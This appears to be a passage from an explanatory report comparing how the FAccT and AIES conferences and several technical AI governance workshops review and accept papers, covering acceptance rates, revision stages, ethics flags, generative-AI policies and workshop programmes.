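$$\frac{933}{985}\times\left(\frac{109}{933}+\frac{304}{933}\times\frac{216}{304}\right)=\frac{325}{985}\approx 33\%$$

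The first round was the hardest stage, and more than half the reviewed papers were rejected there. Of the 413 that remained, 79% were eventually accepted. Two thirds of the accepted papers went through revision first, so outright acceptance in March 2026 was fairly unusual.

The 71% success rate after revision is about normal for this kind of review. CSCW, an ACM conference on how people work together through computers, accepted 152 of 209 revise-and-resubmit papers (73%) in one review cycle.

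### Why the acceptance rate rose

FAccT has accepted a growing share of a growing number of submissions:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 725 | 812 | 985 |
| Accepted papers | about 175 | 218 | 325 |
| Acceptance rate | 24.1% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Time for rebuttal | 48 hours | six days | three days |
| Revision stage | no | no | yes |

Between 2025 and 2026, submissions grew by 21% and accepted papers by 49%. The 2025 chairs had attributed their smaller increase to the high quality of submissions. The 2026 chairs gave the same reason and also cited the benefits of revision.

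Revision could account for the whole 2026 rise in FAccT's acceptance rate. At the 2025 rate, FAccT would have accepted about 264 of the 985 papers, 61 fewer than it did. It accepted 109 in the first round and sent 304 for revision. If area chairs working under the old rules would have accepted about 155 of those 304 as they stood, revision added the 61 extra papers. If they would have accepted more, revision added fewer, and the papers must have been better or the standard lower.

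In 2026, area chairs probably used the new option for many papers that they would previously have accepted with a request for small changes, though nobody outside the committee knows how many. Only 11% of submissions were accepted directly that year, less than half the acceptance rate of the year before, and standards are unlikely to have become that much stricter in one year.

The evidence that submissions have improved is weak, because FAccT does not publish reviewers' scores. Average first-round scores for 2025 and 2026 would help, if reviewers used the scale the same way in both years. "High quality" is the chairs' impression. They read many papers, so their impression is some evidence, but they also have a reason to speak well of their own programme.

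Standards for acceptance may also have dropped. The acceptance rate rose by nearly three points in 2025 without any revision stage, and each year brings new program chairs with their own standards. Revision may also make reviewers a little more lenient, since it is awkward to reject a paper after its authors have spent three weeks making the requested changes. Still, the review teams rejected 88 revised papers, so the second round was not a formality. Revision probably explains most of the rise, and changes in paper quality or reviewing standards probably explain the other few points, but the published figures can't separate those two.

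### Ethics flags and statements

Reviewers and area chairs can tick a box on their forms if a paper raises an ethical concern, and they don't have to prove anything. FAccT's examples include unfair pay for the people who label data, privacy, environmental damage, dangerous materials and warfare. The program chairs look into the concern, can ask extra reviewers with relevant expertise to assess it, and consider the result in the final decision.

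In 2025 reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 papers, about 6% of those that went to review, usually because a study with human participants did not mention approval by an ethics committee. In some cases the authors gave a simple explanation in their rebuttal. Rules on approval differ between countries, institutions and disciplines, so a paper may not mention approval only because the authors' university did not require it.

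According to the author guide, ethics approval may also not be enough. An ethics committee might approve the chatbot audit because it has no human participants. But if some of the 500 questions got the chatbot to reveal other people's benefit claims, printing those questions could cause harm.

Authors cannot see the ethics box on the review form or the comments beside it, so a flag could count against a paper and they would have no chance to reply. The 2025 chairs recommended that reviewers raise ethical concerns in the review itself.

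Authors can address ethics in statements at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. An ethical considerations statement describes the problems they foresaw and what they did about them. It was optional in 2026, but FAccT's guide for 2027 (FAccT, 2026) says papers should include it at submission.

A positionality statement explains how the authors' backgrounds shaped the work. The law professor might disclose having represented tenants against the city. In 2026, authors had to leave this statement out until after acceptance because it could reveal who they were. Reviewers therefore decided without seeing it. For 2027, authors may include one from the start if it doesn't identify them. That will often be difficult, because the details that make a statement useful often identify the author.

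### Text written by language models

For 2026, FAccT banned authors from using large language models to generate text. They could use one to improve grammar or fluency, or to format a table, as long as they disclosed it. Every paper needed a statement on its use of generative AI, even if the authors had used none, and FAccT could desk-reject a paper for failure to disclose.

The ban seems to have been FAccT's own rule, although the 2026 chairs later described it as ACM policy. ACM's authorship policy suggested a sentence for authors to include if they had used ChatGPT to generate parts of a paper. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from another ACM conference, RESPECT, quotes the ACM policy as permitting AI-created content with full disclosure. FAccT's author guide gave "the values of the conference" as the reason for its stricter rule.

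Enforcing the disclosure rule went badly. Some reviewers and area chairs suspected that authors had used a model without saying so, and spent time policing this instead of reviewing the paper. The program chairs called this "a difficult and unpleasant role" and asked their successors for a systematic policy. They did not say how many papers came under suspicion or whether they rejected any for it.

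The rule was hard to enforce partly because it allowed a model to polish an author's sentences but not to write new ones, and a reader who sees only the finished text can't reliably tell which it did. A researcher writing in a second language could use a model as the rule allowed and still appear to have broken it.

Evidence from ICML suggests that many people ignore such bans. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) studied the conference's reviewers, some of whom were barred from using language models at all. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those reviewers admitted to using one anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, so the figure is rough, and people may under-report breaking rules even anonymously. Among reviewers under a more permissive rule, a larger share, 36.5%, reported a use that it did not allow.

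Dudík's experiment also randomly assigned reviewers of a subset of papers to the strict or the permissive rule. The choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions, though reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7% longer. This is somewhat reassuring for FAccT, which also forbids reviewers to let a model write their reviews, because outcomes may not change much if some do so anyway. However, the experiment compared two sets of rules, so it does not show what happens when a reviewer has a model write the entire review.

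FAccT's author guide of August 2026 still banned AI-written papers, but on 15 October, 12 days before the abstract deadline, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced a new policy in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. Authors may now use generative AI to create content if they disclose it properly and take full responsibility for the work. They must disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas. The post's four signatories call themselves the 2027 program chairs, although the call for papers names four other people. The post presumably applies, since it is more recent and explicitly describes a change of policy.

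ACM had also updated its policy. The new version, as quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, drops the expectation that authors disclose every use of a language model and instead sets out what responsible use means.

The new rule gives reviewers less to police, but they may still wonder whether an author has disclosed everything. The August guide gives them a firmer basis for judging a paper, because it makes authors personally responsible for every claim and treats false content as grounds for desk rejection. Checking whether a suspicious reference exists is much easier than working out who wrote a sentence.

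Some reviewers have adopted the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* and decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They say they can't assume the authors chose the claims and are ready to defend them. They accept that AI-sounding prose is imperfect evidence and do not want it to decide on its own whether a paper is accepted. If many FAccT reviewers declined such papers, the conference could have trouble finding reviewers even for those that followed the 2027 rules.

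### What went wrong in 2026, and what changes for 2027

FAccT was already short of reviewers. The pool shrank from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, while submissions rose by a fifth. The 2026 chairs wrote only that the pool had not kept pace with submissions. At three reviews per paper, the average reviewer's load rose from about 3.3 papers to 4.4. The revision stage then added about 900 second readings, or between one and two per reviewer.

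A small group of reviewers and area chairs also stopped responding, so the program chairs had to chase them and then find emergency replacements. The program chairs advised their successors to recruit earlier and to limit everyone to four or five papers.

For 2027, FAccT requires every author to sign up to review. In its 2026 author guide, it only encouraged one author per paper to do so. Authors who don't sign up, or who sign up but don't review, risk having their own papers rejected. This should produce many sign-ups, but reviewers also need previous experience, so many students and newcomers won't qualify. If submissions grow by another 21%, FAccT will need about 850 reviewers to keep the average at four papers each.

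Submissions to FAccT could grow much faster than that. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, now limits each author to five submissions in response to a flood of papers, which it attributes to AI tools that make papers easier to produce. FAccT's call has no such limit, but its papers may be harder to mass-produce when they involve interviews or fieldwork.

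The second problem was thin reviews. The chairs admitted that some had too little detail to help either the authors or the area chair, and they blamed the timetable. The 2027 cycle is seven weeks longer:

| Stage | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to first decision | 48 days, as planned | 49 days |
| Time to revise | about 25 days | 37 days |
| Revised paper to final decision | about 19 days | 54 days |
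| Submission to final decision | 92 days | 140 days |

Nearly all the extra time comes after the first decision. Authors get more than five weeks to revise, although the holidays fall in the middle. Anyone who needs a visa also benefits, because final decisions will come about 90 days before the meeting instead of about 70. But the first round, in which most rejections happen, is only a day longer than before. Reviewers get more of that round for reading and discussion, because they no longer wait for rebuttals.

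The third complaint came from authors who had made the changes the meta-review asked for but whose papers the chairs still rejected. The 2026 chairs defended these decisions, pointing out that revision can make an existing flaw more visible or leave a paper less coherent. A legal analysis added to the chatbot audit at a reviewer's request, for instance, might turn out to be poor. The chairs considered the requested changes necessary for acceptance but not a guarantee of it, and thought future chairs should make this clearer.

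The 2027 process divides the middle option into minor and major revision. An author with a minor revision can reasonably expect a better than 71% chance of acceptance, while an author with a major revision might decide to spend the five weeks on a submission elsewhere. Both kinds of paper go back to the reviewers, and the program chairs can still reject them.

FAccT is also adding senior area chairs, a layer between the area chairs and the program chairs. An area chair can ask one for help deciding on a revised paper, and the senior area chairs join the program chairs for the final calibration. This gives revised papers some protection against an area chair with unusual standards. However, the senior area chairs appear only in the second round in the August guide, so the program chairs still handle first-round calibration alone.

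The change to the rebuttal makes that first round more important. For FAccT 2027, authors will submit their rebuttal with the revised paper, after the first decision. This suits authors who get to revise, because they can explain their changes and answer the reviewers at the same time. Authors whose papers the chairs reject in the first round will have no chance to reply. The chairs rejected 56% of reviewed papers in the first round for FAccT 2026, but those authors had three days to point out a reviewer's mistake. If a reviewer of the chatbot audit misreads 40% as 4% for FAccT 2027, only another reviewer or the area chair can catch the mistake before first decisions are due on 22 December 2026.

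## How AIES selects papers

AIES decides faster than FAccT and explains less about how it selects papers. For the 2026 meeting, authors received decisions eight weeks after the paper deadline, compared with about 13 weeks at FAccT, including its revision stage.

### What authors submit

By 14 May, authors registered a provisional title and abstract and chose one or more subject areas. The program chairs used these entries to predict the workload and adjust the reviewing committee. FAccT fixed the list of authors at this stage, but AIES let authors change it until the paper was due a week later. This helps a technical team that realises late that it needs a lawyer as a co-author.

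The ten-page limit includes figures and tables. References are extra, but they have to be "non-discursive", so authors can't put commentary in them. This matters to lawyers, who often put much of their argument in the footnotes.

Authors may add one page for three optional statements. Two cover ethical considerations and the authors' own position, as at FAccT. The third, an adverse impact statement, covers harm that the research might cause. Authors can't use the extra page to discuss weaknesses in their methods, because that discussion belongs in the main paper. AIES collects the statements with the anonymous submission, so authors have to describe their backgrounds without identifying themselves.

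Under the 2026 rules, authors could not include text generated by a language model unless it was part of an experiment, though they could use a model to polish their own writing. AIES's *Call for Papers* (2025) had the same rule. Neither call asks authors to disclose the polishing. FAccT now allows generated text for 2027 if authors disclose it, so a team that wants to be able to submit to either conference should write its own text and keep a record of any help from a model.

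### Who reviews the papers

The committee has two levels. For the 2025 meeting, it had 648 ordinary members and 42 senior members, according to the programme guide (AIES, 2025). Senior members at computer science conferences usually do the same job as FAccT's area chairs. If they did so at AIES, each oversaw about 18 papers. FAccT's area chairs oversaw about seven each in 2026, so they could give each paper more attention.

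The 2026 call does not state how many reviews each paper gets, what scores reviewers give or how the chairs match papers to reviewers. It mentions no rebuttal or revision stage, and its timetable has no date for either. The conference website lists the committee's members and has a page of frequently asked questions, but the call contains nothing like FAccT's published forms and guides.

The most worrying omission is that AIES does not state that authors can reply to reviews. Unless the chairs ask authors for a response, only a committee member can catch a reviewer's mistake, as in the first round at FAccT 2027.

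Accepted authors give either a talk or a poster. The 2025 chairs regarded the two as equally prestigious and assigned papers to make each session coherent. The programme had seven paper sessions and four discussion sessions, and those on the first day had four papers each. If the rest were the same size, about 44 of the 238 accepted papers got a talk, or under a fifth. At least one author of every paper has to attend, because AAAI does not allow remote presentations.

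### Program chairs from four fields

The most distinctive feature of AIES is that it aims each year to have program co-chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. The 2026 co-chairs were Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington; S. Matthew Liao, a philosopher at New York University; Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a media scholar at Utrecht; and Daniel Schiff, who works on technology policy at Purdue.

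AIES doesn't always fill all four places, at least at first. The 2025 call named four chairs, including Lorena Flórez Rojas, a legal scholar at Groningen, but the programme guide and the proceedings name only the other three. AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists three people and omits Schäfer, who presumably joined later.

Having chairs from different fields could make a real difference to how a governance paper is judged. For example, a paper might argue from past court cases that a company should be bound by promises its AI agent makes to customers. The paper would have no data or experiment, so a computer scientist might wonder what its result is. A chair with a background in law would recognise the method and know whom to ask for a review. That chair could also spot a paper that impresses engineers but gets the law wrong.

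Some evidence suggests that the organisers look for reviewers outside computer science. In *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, Ericson asked a mailing list of internet researchers to nominate themselves or their colleagues for either level of the committee. Many people on such a list are social scientists. The message set no minimum experience, although the chairs may have checked nominees' experience afterwards.

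The accepted papers are varied. The 2026 proceedings include one on fairness in logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and another on AI alignment and fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in someone else's interest. This variety alone doesn't show that AIES's chairs are responsible for it, because FAccT also publishes a wide mix and relies on focus areas to find suitable reviewers. Acceptance rates by discipline would be better evidence, especially if lawyers and philosophers did as well as computer scientists, but the 2025 programme guide doesn't break down papers or reviewers by field.

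### How many papers get in

The 2025 guide does give totals for every year since the conference began. The rates and the last column are calculated from them.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Committee members | Papers per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 37.7% | 44 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 31.8% | 88 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 33.6% | 80 | 2.6 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38.1% | 93 | 3.0 |
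| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 33.6% | 163 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 28.7% | 139 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32.1% | 219 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 31.8% | 690 | 1.1 |

The 748 papers counted for 2025 exclude "a handful" that the chairs desk-rejected before review, so the acceptance rate as a share of all submissions was very slightly lower.

Submissions roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, and the chairs accepted more papers in proportion, so the acceptance rate stayed close to one in three. The rate was lower in 2023 than in 2025, and the same in 2019 as in 2025, although the general chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive so far. They may have meant the number or quality of submissions.

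The committee grew even faster than submissions, from 219 people in 2024 to 690 in 2025. If each paper got three reviews, as at FAccT, the average reviewer's load fell from more than six papers to about three. Lighter loads should produce more careful reviews, though many of the added members probably had not reviewed for the conference before.

AIES accepted a larger share of papers than FAccT in 2024 and 2025. FAccT's acceptance rate in 2026 was about the same as AIES's in 2025. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of difficulty, because a conference that attracts weak submissions can reject most of them without having high standards.

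The organisers' call, the title pages of the proceedings and the programme preview give no totals for 2026, so there is no acceptance rate to compare. The length of the proceedings gives a rough minimum for accepted papers. According to AAAI, the three issues containing the 2025 main track had 2,944 pages, or about 12 per accepted paper. The 2026 main track runs past page 2,470. If its papers have the same average length, AIES accepted at least 200, which could be a quarter or half of the submissions.

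### The proceedings and the student programme

AAAI Press publishes the proceedings online in several issues, with the program chairs as editors. The 2026 volume has four issues, and the last also contains student abstracts. A few entries in the main track are two pages long and labelled "Extended Abstract", such as one by James Edgell and colleagues on testing language models for second-language teaching (pages 873 and 874). Their authors probably used the option to keep the full text for a journal.

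The student programme has its own selection process. Under AIES's *Call for Papers (Students)* (2026), any PhD student with relevant interests could apply, with or without a paper in the main track. Students with a main-track paper still had to apply separately. The organisers judged the quality and relevance of the work, the student's progress, the contribution to diversity and how much the student would benefit from attending.

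Each application may have only one author, because the programme is meant to support a researcher rather than a particular project. Applicants also submit a cover sheet and a one-page financial statement, according to AIES's *Submission Packet Instructions*. Accepted students get free registration and a travel stipend that depends on need and available funds. At the conference they give a short talk, present a poster, meet in small groups and receive advice from senior scholars. AI Matters lists the US National Science Foundation and ACM's AI group as sponsors of the programme for 2024.

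A law student whose department rarely pays for conferences might not go without the money. The timing also helps, since students in 2026 heard on 29 June, more than two weeks before main-track authors did.

### Choosing between AIES and FAccT

For a governance author whose paper suits both conferences, the procedures differ in several ways that could affect the choice:

| | FAccT 2026 | AIES 2026 |
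|---|---|---|
| Length, without references | 14 single-column pages | 10 two-column pages |
| Reviews per paper | Typically three | Not stated in the call |
| Reply to reviewers | Three days, up to 5,000 characters | None mentioned in the call |
| Revision before the final decision | For about a third of reviewed papers | None mentioned in the call |
| Review documents | Guides and forms for reviewers and area chairs | Call for papers, FAQ and committee lists |

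The difference in length is smaller than it looks because a two-column page holds much more text. The difference in revision matters more. It makes FAccT the better choice for an author with a good idea and an untidy draft, while AIES suits an author with a finished paper who wants a quick answer.

FAccT's published review forms are most useful to people new to computer science conferences. A lawyer, for example, can read the exact questions reviewers will answer and write the paper with those questions in mind. An AIES author has to work from the call for papers or ask someone who has reviewed for the conference.

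Readership is harder to compare. FAccT is larger, so a paper there probably reaches more people who study the social effects of computing. AIES papers may be easier for an outsider to follow, since their authors have to write for several disciplines. Both conferences aim to influence policy, but an author who wants a particular regulator to read a paper should probably send it to them directly.

### Governance at the 2026 meeting

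Governance was prominent in Malmö. Smith lists a panel called "Who Sets the Terms? AI Governance as Geopolitics", whose speakers included Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament. One of the six paper sessions was on law, regulation and accountability, and another was on auditing and evaluation. A discussion session was about participation, sovereignty and power.

Two of the four keynotes were also about governance. Stefan Larsson spoke about the Nordic public sector, and Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, spoke about deregulation. In the abstract AIES published, Wachter argues that large technology companies lobbied successfully to revise the AI Act and to shelve a planned EU law on AI liability, and that nobody has assessed the harmful consequences. One would be that some people harmed by AI no longer have any legal remedy. Wachter proposes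 treating the public as a shareholder in AI companies "in all but name", entitled to socially useful technology in return for its investment.

Several papers also addressed the AI Act. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, Sarah Cen and Frederike Zufall wrote about defining and measuring risk under the Act. Toni Lorente's paper, which AAAI printed in the third issue, covers risk management for general-purpose AI with "systemic risks", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. Alicia DeVrio and David Gray Widder challenged algorithm audits, a method popular at both conferences, in *No More Plaudits for Algorithm Audits*, which they describe as a provocation.

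None of the ten session themes was about severe risks from advanced AI, although AIES lists control and scalable oversight among its topics. AIES does accept such work, including Lorente's paper and one by Stelling and colleagues, who interviewed experts about governing AI through evaluations. Most papers at the meeting were on systems already in use, as the call had encouraged.

Some of the work overlapped closely with FAccT's. Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo's paper in AAAI's fourth issue examines how equally good models for predicting who will reoffend can disagree about individuals. Frohnapfel and colleagues had applied the same statistical idea to the AI Act at FAccT less than four months earlier.

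## How technical AI governance workshops work

The organisers of an AI governance workshop have to win a place at a larger conference before they can select papers, whereas FAccT and AIES select papers for a meeting that is already going ahead.

### How ICML picks its workshops

ICML's 2026 call for workshops limited proposals to two pages, excluding references and the organisers' CVs. Within that limit, organisers had to cover the topic, a timetable, the workshop's history and a list of speakers showing who had confirmed. Each team could have at most eight organisers. ICML paid no travel costs but gave each accepted workshop five free registrations.

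In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, workshop chairs Neu and Paquette (2026) report that they received 247 proposals and accepted 44, or 18%. The year before, ICML received about 150 proposals and had 33 workshops, according to its fact sheet (ICML, 2025), or about 22%.

The chairs, Neu and Paquette, used no outside reviewers. In the first round, one of them read each proposal and dropped it if it had any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or an organiser without a clear role. About 70 remained, and the chairs were confident that all of them would have made great workshops, but the venue didn't have enough space. They grouped these proposals by topic, compared similar ones, reread them all and settled the list over several video calls. They admit that some of the last choices reflected "our personal taste as scientists". A field can therefore lose its workshop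 for a year even if both chairs liked the proposal.

Governance proposals may have had an advantage in 2026 because they probably had fewer close rivals. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs could accept only a handful of them. The chairs mention governance among the many less common topics.

Other conferences select workshops differently. EurIPS, a European counterpart to NeurIPS that met in Copenhagen in December 2025, received 52 workshop proposals. It recruited 39 reviewers within a few days, and nearly every proposal got three reviews in under a week (EurIPS, 2025). Having more reviewers reduces the influence of one person's taste, although two chairs who read every proposal can compare them more consistently.

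A workshop that has already run isn't guaranteed a place again. ICML warns in its call that first "or perhaps second" editions are more likely to succeed than long-running series, because the conference wants to give new groups and themes a chance. Neu and Paquette decided case by case whether to renew a workshop or let a different group run one on the same topic. They accepted at least two third editions, so the preference for newer workshops isn't absolute. But even with a 50% chance of acceptance each year, a workshop would have only a one in eight chance of running three years in a row.

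### The research agenda behind the ICML series

Four of the eight people who organised the first technical AI governance workshop had already helped write *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a long agenda for the field. The paper starts from the observation that people who want to govern AI often lack both information and tools. Its 33 authors came from universities, think tanks and a few companies.

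Technical work can help AI governance in three ways. It can help predict problems, for example by tracking progress in AI-generated video to estimate how bad deepfakes will get. It can help policymakers choose between options such as registration and disclosure, since technical details may determine which works better. It can also make a rule enforceable, for example by giving outside auditors more reliable ways to test a model.

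Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by what someone needs to be able to do, which they call a capacity:

| Capacity | What it involves | One of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Measuring what a system does to people after its release |
| Access | Letting outsiders study systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Opening a training dataset to researchers without exposing private information |
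| Verification | Checking claims about how a system works or how a developer built it | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Preventing someone from stealing a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | Translating a policy goal into a requirement that engineers can meet |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects develop | Assessing AI's environmental impact |

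The first four capacities each apply to four targets (data, computing hardware, models and deployment), forming a grid of 16 boxes. The box for verification and data, for instance, includes the problem of proving what data a developer used to train a model. A copyright regulator would want a solution, as would an inspector checking that a company had kept dangerous biological information out of the training set. The last two capacities apply to all the targets together.

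The agenda leaves out work whose only aim is to make AI systems safer or fairer. A training method that makes a chatbot more honest would not count, but a test that lets a regulator check a company's claim that its chatbot is honest would. This boundary can be hard to apply because researchers often use the same test to improve a system and to check claims about it.

Watermarking is the agenda's main example of policy getting ahead of technology. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated text or images that a detection program can pick up but people can't notice. Governments in Europe, Britain and the United States have taken up the idea, but Reuel and colleagues found it unclear whether current methods do what policymakers want or will still work as AI improves. A detector is of little use if anyone can remove the watermark by having another model rephrase the text.

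A related position paper, which Soder wrote with Reuel, Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the tools available. Soder writes in *Position Paper at ICML* that the documents often assume technical solutions that don't exist. Both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order required developers to evaluate advanced models for severe risks. Many of those risks had no evaluation, and it was often unclear whether the existing evaluations measured the right thing. The paper urged researchers to work on these gaps and collaborate more with policymakers. It also argued that governments need more technical staff to judge whether proposed standards are feasible.

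President Trump has revoked the American order in that example, but the European duty is still law. The comparison dates from 2024, so it is better evidence of why the workshop began than of which tools are missing now.

When the available tools can't do what a policy requires, sometimes the policy should change instead of researchers developing better tools. If no watermark survives rephrasing, for example, a government could drop its watermarking requirement and pursue the people who run disinformation campaigns. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) therefore calls for two-way communication, with policymakers setting the goals and technical experts working out what is feasible.

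Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the tools are hypothetical and might not be possible to build. Some tools conflict, since giving outsiders broad access to a model makes it harder to keep secure. Others could do harm. For example, a chip that reports what its owner is computing might expose a secret AI project, but a government could use the same chip to spy on legitimate users.

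### The first workshop, in Vancouver

The organisers of the 2025 workshop wanted to bring machine learning researchers and policy experts together. In their abstract on ICML's programme, they promised that both technical and policy specialists would review each submission. FAccT matches papers to reviewers by focus area, but its guides contain no such promise. For a paper on tamper-proof seals for AI chips, an engineer could judge whether someone could defeat the seal, and a policy specialist might ask whether any inspector would have the legal right to examine it.

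Under ICML's 2025 timetable, workshop organisers learned on 18 March whether they had a slot and had to send all authors a decision by 9 June. In those 12 weeks they had to publish a call for papers, collect submissions, find reviewers from two professions and decide which papers to accept.

The programme from Bucknall and colleagues lists 27 contributed papers. Five were scheduled as talks, most about ten minutes long, and the other 22 presumably appeared only as posters. The programme doesn't give the number of submissions, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate to compare with FAccT or AIES.

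One of the five talks was on *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report about building checks into AI hardware. Its ten authors, who included several professors of electrical engineering and staff of RAND and the Future of Life Institute, trace the report to a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised in August 2024. The report had been public for about two months before the talk in Vancouver, so they could discuss finished work with people who might use it, whereas other authors could bring early drafts.

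The keynote speaker was Lucilla Sioli, who heads the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the abstract, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli lists four things the office was working on:

- codes of practice, to guide companies on following the rules
- a tender on AI safety, meaning a contract that outside bidders compete for, to build up the office's ability to evaluate models and enforce the law
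- a network of evaluators, to improve the science of testing
- a scientific panel, to give technical advice on enforcement

Part of the talk covered how to engage with these projects, so a researcher who had built a new test for dangerous capabilities could find out where to send it. The talk was timely, because the Act's duties for companies that develop general-purpose models began to apply two weeks later.

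Besides giving speeches, staff of the AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held "office hours" among the posters during an extended lunch break. ICML listed the session as *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours with UK AISI* (2025). The British and American bodies test advanced models for their governments. In *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, Soder also expected people from the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

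Regulators rarely visit poster sessions at machine learning conferences. When one does, an author could ask which results an inspector would trust. However, all four bodies come from North America or Europe, so an author whose tool was meant for an agreement with China could have learned only what one side thought of it.

Interest in the workshop extended beyond people who had written papers for it. The event page for the evening social, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (TAIG @ ICML, 2025), lists 225 people as having attended. Anyone interested could sign up for the social, so this figure is only a rough guide to workshop attendance.

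### The second edition, in Seoul

The workshop returned on 10 July 2026. ICML lists only Lisa Soder and Kevin Wei as organisers, perhaps because every proposal had to name two contacts.

ICML told workshop organisers on 20 March that they had a place on the programme. It suggested 24 April as the deadline for papers and required decisions on them by 15 May. Organisers who used the suggested deadline had five weeks to attract submissions and three weeks to review them.

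Other workshops also cover AI governance, so whether the field lacks a consistent, dedicated venue, as Soder and Wei argued in their proposal, depends on what counts as "dedicated". AIGOV, the International AI Governance Workshop, is in its third edition and expected 120 to 150 people. But the topics in its earlier call include prompt engineering and fine-tuning, which are mostly ways to get better results from a model. Researchers working on verification or audits would find many papers there that have little to do with governance. ICML itself has hosted workshops on generative AI and law, which are closer to the field but concentrate on legal issues such as intellectual property and privacy.

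Soder and Wei are therefore roughly right that no other venue has quite this subject. Their own workshop is dedicated to it, but can't be a consistent venue as long as new chairs decide each year whether it takes place. A third edition would also lose whatever advantage ICML gives to newer series.

The listing has no submission or acceptance figures for 2026 either. The best indication of scale is a dataset of the whole conference, Hugging Face's *icml 2026* (2026), which lists 4,943 workshop entries and 5,872 main-conference papers. The workshop entries, which include some invited talks, average about 115 for each of the 43 workshops covered. The governance workshop could have had far more or far fewer.

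MIRI contributed six papers to the workshop, including the best paper. These were about 5% of the papers if the workshop was of average size, but more than a fifth if it was no bigger than it was in Vancouver.

The six papers had only four lead authors between them: Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher, Robi Rahman and Naci Cankaya. The first three had also been among the authors in Vancouver. In a young field, a few full-time researchers can produce a large part of a programme because few other teams work on the same problems.

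All six papers also share the broad aim of making it possible to restrict the development of advanced AI. A typical one is *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues. Like the best paper, it is meant for rival states that have agreed to limit AI. These states don't want to reveal their data and don't trust each other's equipment.

Cankaya and colleagues propose to tap every wire that carries information into or out of the building, using a device whose design both sides know. The device first cleans the traffic to remove hidden messages. It then computes a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. A copy of the hash goes to another site. The inspectors never see the data, but they can later demand that the owner send the same inputs again, and then check that the hashes match.

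The scheme depends on finding every wire. The owner could still run something forbidden inside the building, but getting the results out would be much harder, and a secretly trained model is of limited use if it can never leave.

Work like this fits the verification part of the agenda very well. But the posters in Seoul included a lot of arguments for one kind of policy, and an official who took them as a cross-section of the field could have overestimated the support for it.

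### Workshops at NeurIPS and EurIPS

Regulatable ML, a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, focused more on law. The suggested topics in its call for papers included testing modelled on the AI Act's conformity assessments, the checks that a high-risk product must pass before sale, and liability for harm caused by "misaligned or compromised AI agents". A FAccT reviewer might have considered the liability topic hypothetical at the time.

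The EurIPS workshop in December 2025 was about private governance, the ways insurers, certifiers and large customers can push AI companies to behave better. For example, an insurer might charge a hospital more to cover a diagnostic system that no outsider had tested, giving the hospital a reason to buy a tested one. According to the EurIPS call, the workshop accepted papers on the design of markets and institutions for private governance and on technical tools for them. The organisers regarded private governance as a complement to regulation rather than a substitute for it.

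Officials also had a large part in the EurIPS workshop. The programme includes a talk by Carlos Mougan and Wout Schellaert of the EU AI Office on proportionality in risk evaluations. Oliver Makins of the UK AI Security Institute spoke on testing whether AI agents take actions that nobody approved. Mougan had been one of the eight organisers in Vancouver, so the officials and researchers at these workshops are partly the same people.

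Civil society groups and lawyers had a bigger role than in Vancouver. Tina Park, an affiliate of the Center for Democracy and Technology, spoke about the insurance industry, and the law professor Gabriel Weil spoke about using lawsuits to reduce catastrophic risk. EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* (2025) also lists Lara Groves and Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI's effects on society. One of the six short talks by authors was about whether companies that charge for AI by the token overcharge customers, and another was about combining machine unlearning (removing particular data from a trained model) with regulation.

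Both workshops reviewed papers very quickly:

| Workshop | Papers due | Decisions due | Time for review | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatable ML, NeurIPS | 29 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 24 days | December 2025 |
| Private AI Governance, EurIPS | 17 October 2025 | 31 October 2025 | 14 days | 7 December 2025 |
| TAIGR, ICML | 24 April 2026, as ICML suggested | 15 May 2026 | 21 days | 10 July 2026 |

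Host conferences largely set the schedule for workshop review. NeurIPS (2025) suggested a deadline of 22 August for workshop papers and required decisions by 22 September. The Regulatable ML workshop gave authors an extra week, which shortened its review period by a week.

### Speed and depth of review

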